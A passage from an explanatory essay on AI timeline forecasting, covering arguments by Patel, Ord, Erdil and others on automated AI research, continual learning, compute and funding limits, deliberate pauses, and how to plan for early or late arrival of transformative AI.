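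AI that can automate AI research must also become capable of other work. Patel argues that improvements in learning methods usually spread. Google researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked well for generating images. Developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models are now useful in many other fields. GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything, though Patel still can't use it as a video editor. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models.

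That comparison can support either side. It shows that abilities do spread, but also that a system can be superhuman at mathematics for some time before it can replace an ordinary editor. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the coming year's gains will widen that gap. Epoch AI's November test is some evidence for their view, since no model produced acceptable work on any task. However, the best score had risen quickly since October.

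### Learning on the job

Patel has argued since mid-2025 that the lack of continual learning makes models much less useful than their test scores suggest. In December 2025 he used this argument against people who expected AGI soon. If a machine that learns like a person were close, he wrote, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed". There would be no reason to train a model to use Excel when it could soon learn Excel on the job, as a new employee does.

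He still thinks models lack this ability, but he now expects AI researchers to supply it, so its absence no longer makes him expect a long wait.

Whether that is reasonable depends on what kind of problem it is. If the solution is a new combination of known methods, as Douglas thinks the transformer was, AI should find it quickly. According to Smith, Patel estimates that today's AIs already work at about ten times human speed. At that speed, a discovery that would take people two years would take about ten weeks, if experiments don't slow it down. If the solution requires a new way of thinking about learning, Ord's observation about mathematics applies, and faster work on known ideas may not help.

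Past discoveries cannot settle whether AGI needs a new idea, because people can nearly always find the ingredients of an idea once they know it. Some of the events that forecasters expect next year won't settle it either. Erdil thinks that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, yet his median forecast is 2040. A better test would be how much practice the AI needs. Mastering a new game in a few hours, as people do, would count against the need for a new idea, but winning after the equivalent of a thousand years of play would show very little.

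### Chips, money and deliberate slowing

Patel cites figures that suggest how quickly companies are handing research over to AI. The heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

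These figures describe how much AI the companies use, and seven times the spending need not bring seven times the progress. Naam argues that AI research has sharply diminishing returns, so just maintaining the present pace requires exponentially more money and computing power. On this view, growth will slow when investors or chip factories can't keep up, even if AI can do all the research.

The largest companies can postpone that for a while by taking more of the world's chips. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on a podcast in August that about a third of the computing power coming online this year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two companies got all of it, they would have three times as much new computing power, but they could make that gain only once. Epoch AI reported that new capacity was growing 2.5 times a year, a rate that would give them the same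 increase in about 14 months without a larger share.

Shortages of chips and money matter most to forecasters who, like Erdil, doubt the feedback effect. Someone who expects software to become a thousand times as efficient in three years can largely ignore the supply of chips during that time.

Governments or companies could also slow development on purpose. Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong.

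His 1 in 3 chance assumes that nobody slows down. Suppose a forecaster accepts that estimate but sees a 40% chance of a pause that would cut the risk to 5%. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 5%, or about 22%.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it will end in superintelligence. But they think changes in people and organisations will determine how soon AI transforms society. This would delay a SAR much less than it would delay dates that depend on employment or economic growth.

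### Planning for early and late dates

In his Forethought essay criticising single-date forecasts, Ord argues that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by spreading their own forecasts widely. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

One of Ord's reasons against a narrow forecast is that it requires great confidence that other people are wrong, when many of them are as clever and well informed as the forecaster and some come from fields with different evidence. His other reason is that individual experts are less certain than their medians suggest. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks combining the three is a reasonable approach. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's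 forecast had moved later and Erdil's earlier.

Disagreement is a weaker reason for a wide forecast when some of those disagreeing have not looked at the latest evidence. Ord wrote before METR's assessment and Christiano's warning, and a forecaster who takes those seriously should now give more weight to the next two years. The forecast can still include late dates, because the assessment did not settle whether faster AI research leads quickly to AGI in every field.

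Ord describes two mistakes that officials could make with a wide forecast. The first is to choose whichever date is convenient because the experts cannot rule it out. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait until the experts agree, which will probably not happen until AI is already transforming the world and only the crudest responses are possible.

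He recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to prepare for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least ready. His advice to people who already work on AI risk is nearly the opposite, because they may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students.

If AGI arrives late, the world will have changed by then. The United States will have held two more presidential elections by 2035. Today's leading AI companies may have collapsed after a financial bubble burst, and China may have built its own chip industry in response to export controls. Ord therefore suggests putting less effort into plans that depend on particular politicians or companies, and avoiding claims that would discredit the whole field if nothing dramatic happened for a decade. Mowshowitz,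 who expects AGI much sooner, similarly rejects both plans that would take too long if it arrived in 2027 and plans that would fail if it did not.

Ord uses the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. With Kokotajlo's odds, it would keep less than half, so it would be worth writing only if it would otherwise be more than twice as valuable as the best quick project. Work on AI safety may also do more good now, while few people are doing it, which is another reason to favour quick projects. Ord still guesses that people whose best option would take five to ten years to have an effect should choose it about half the time.
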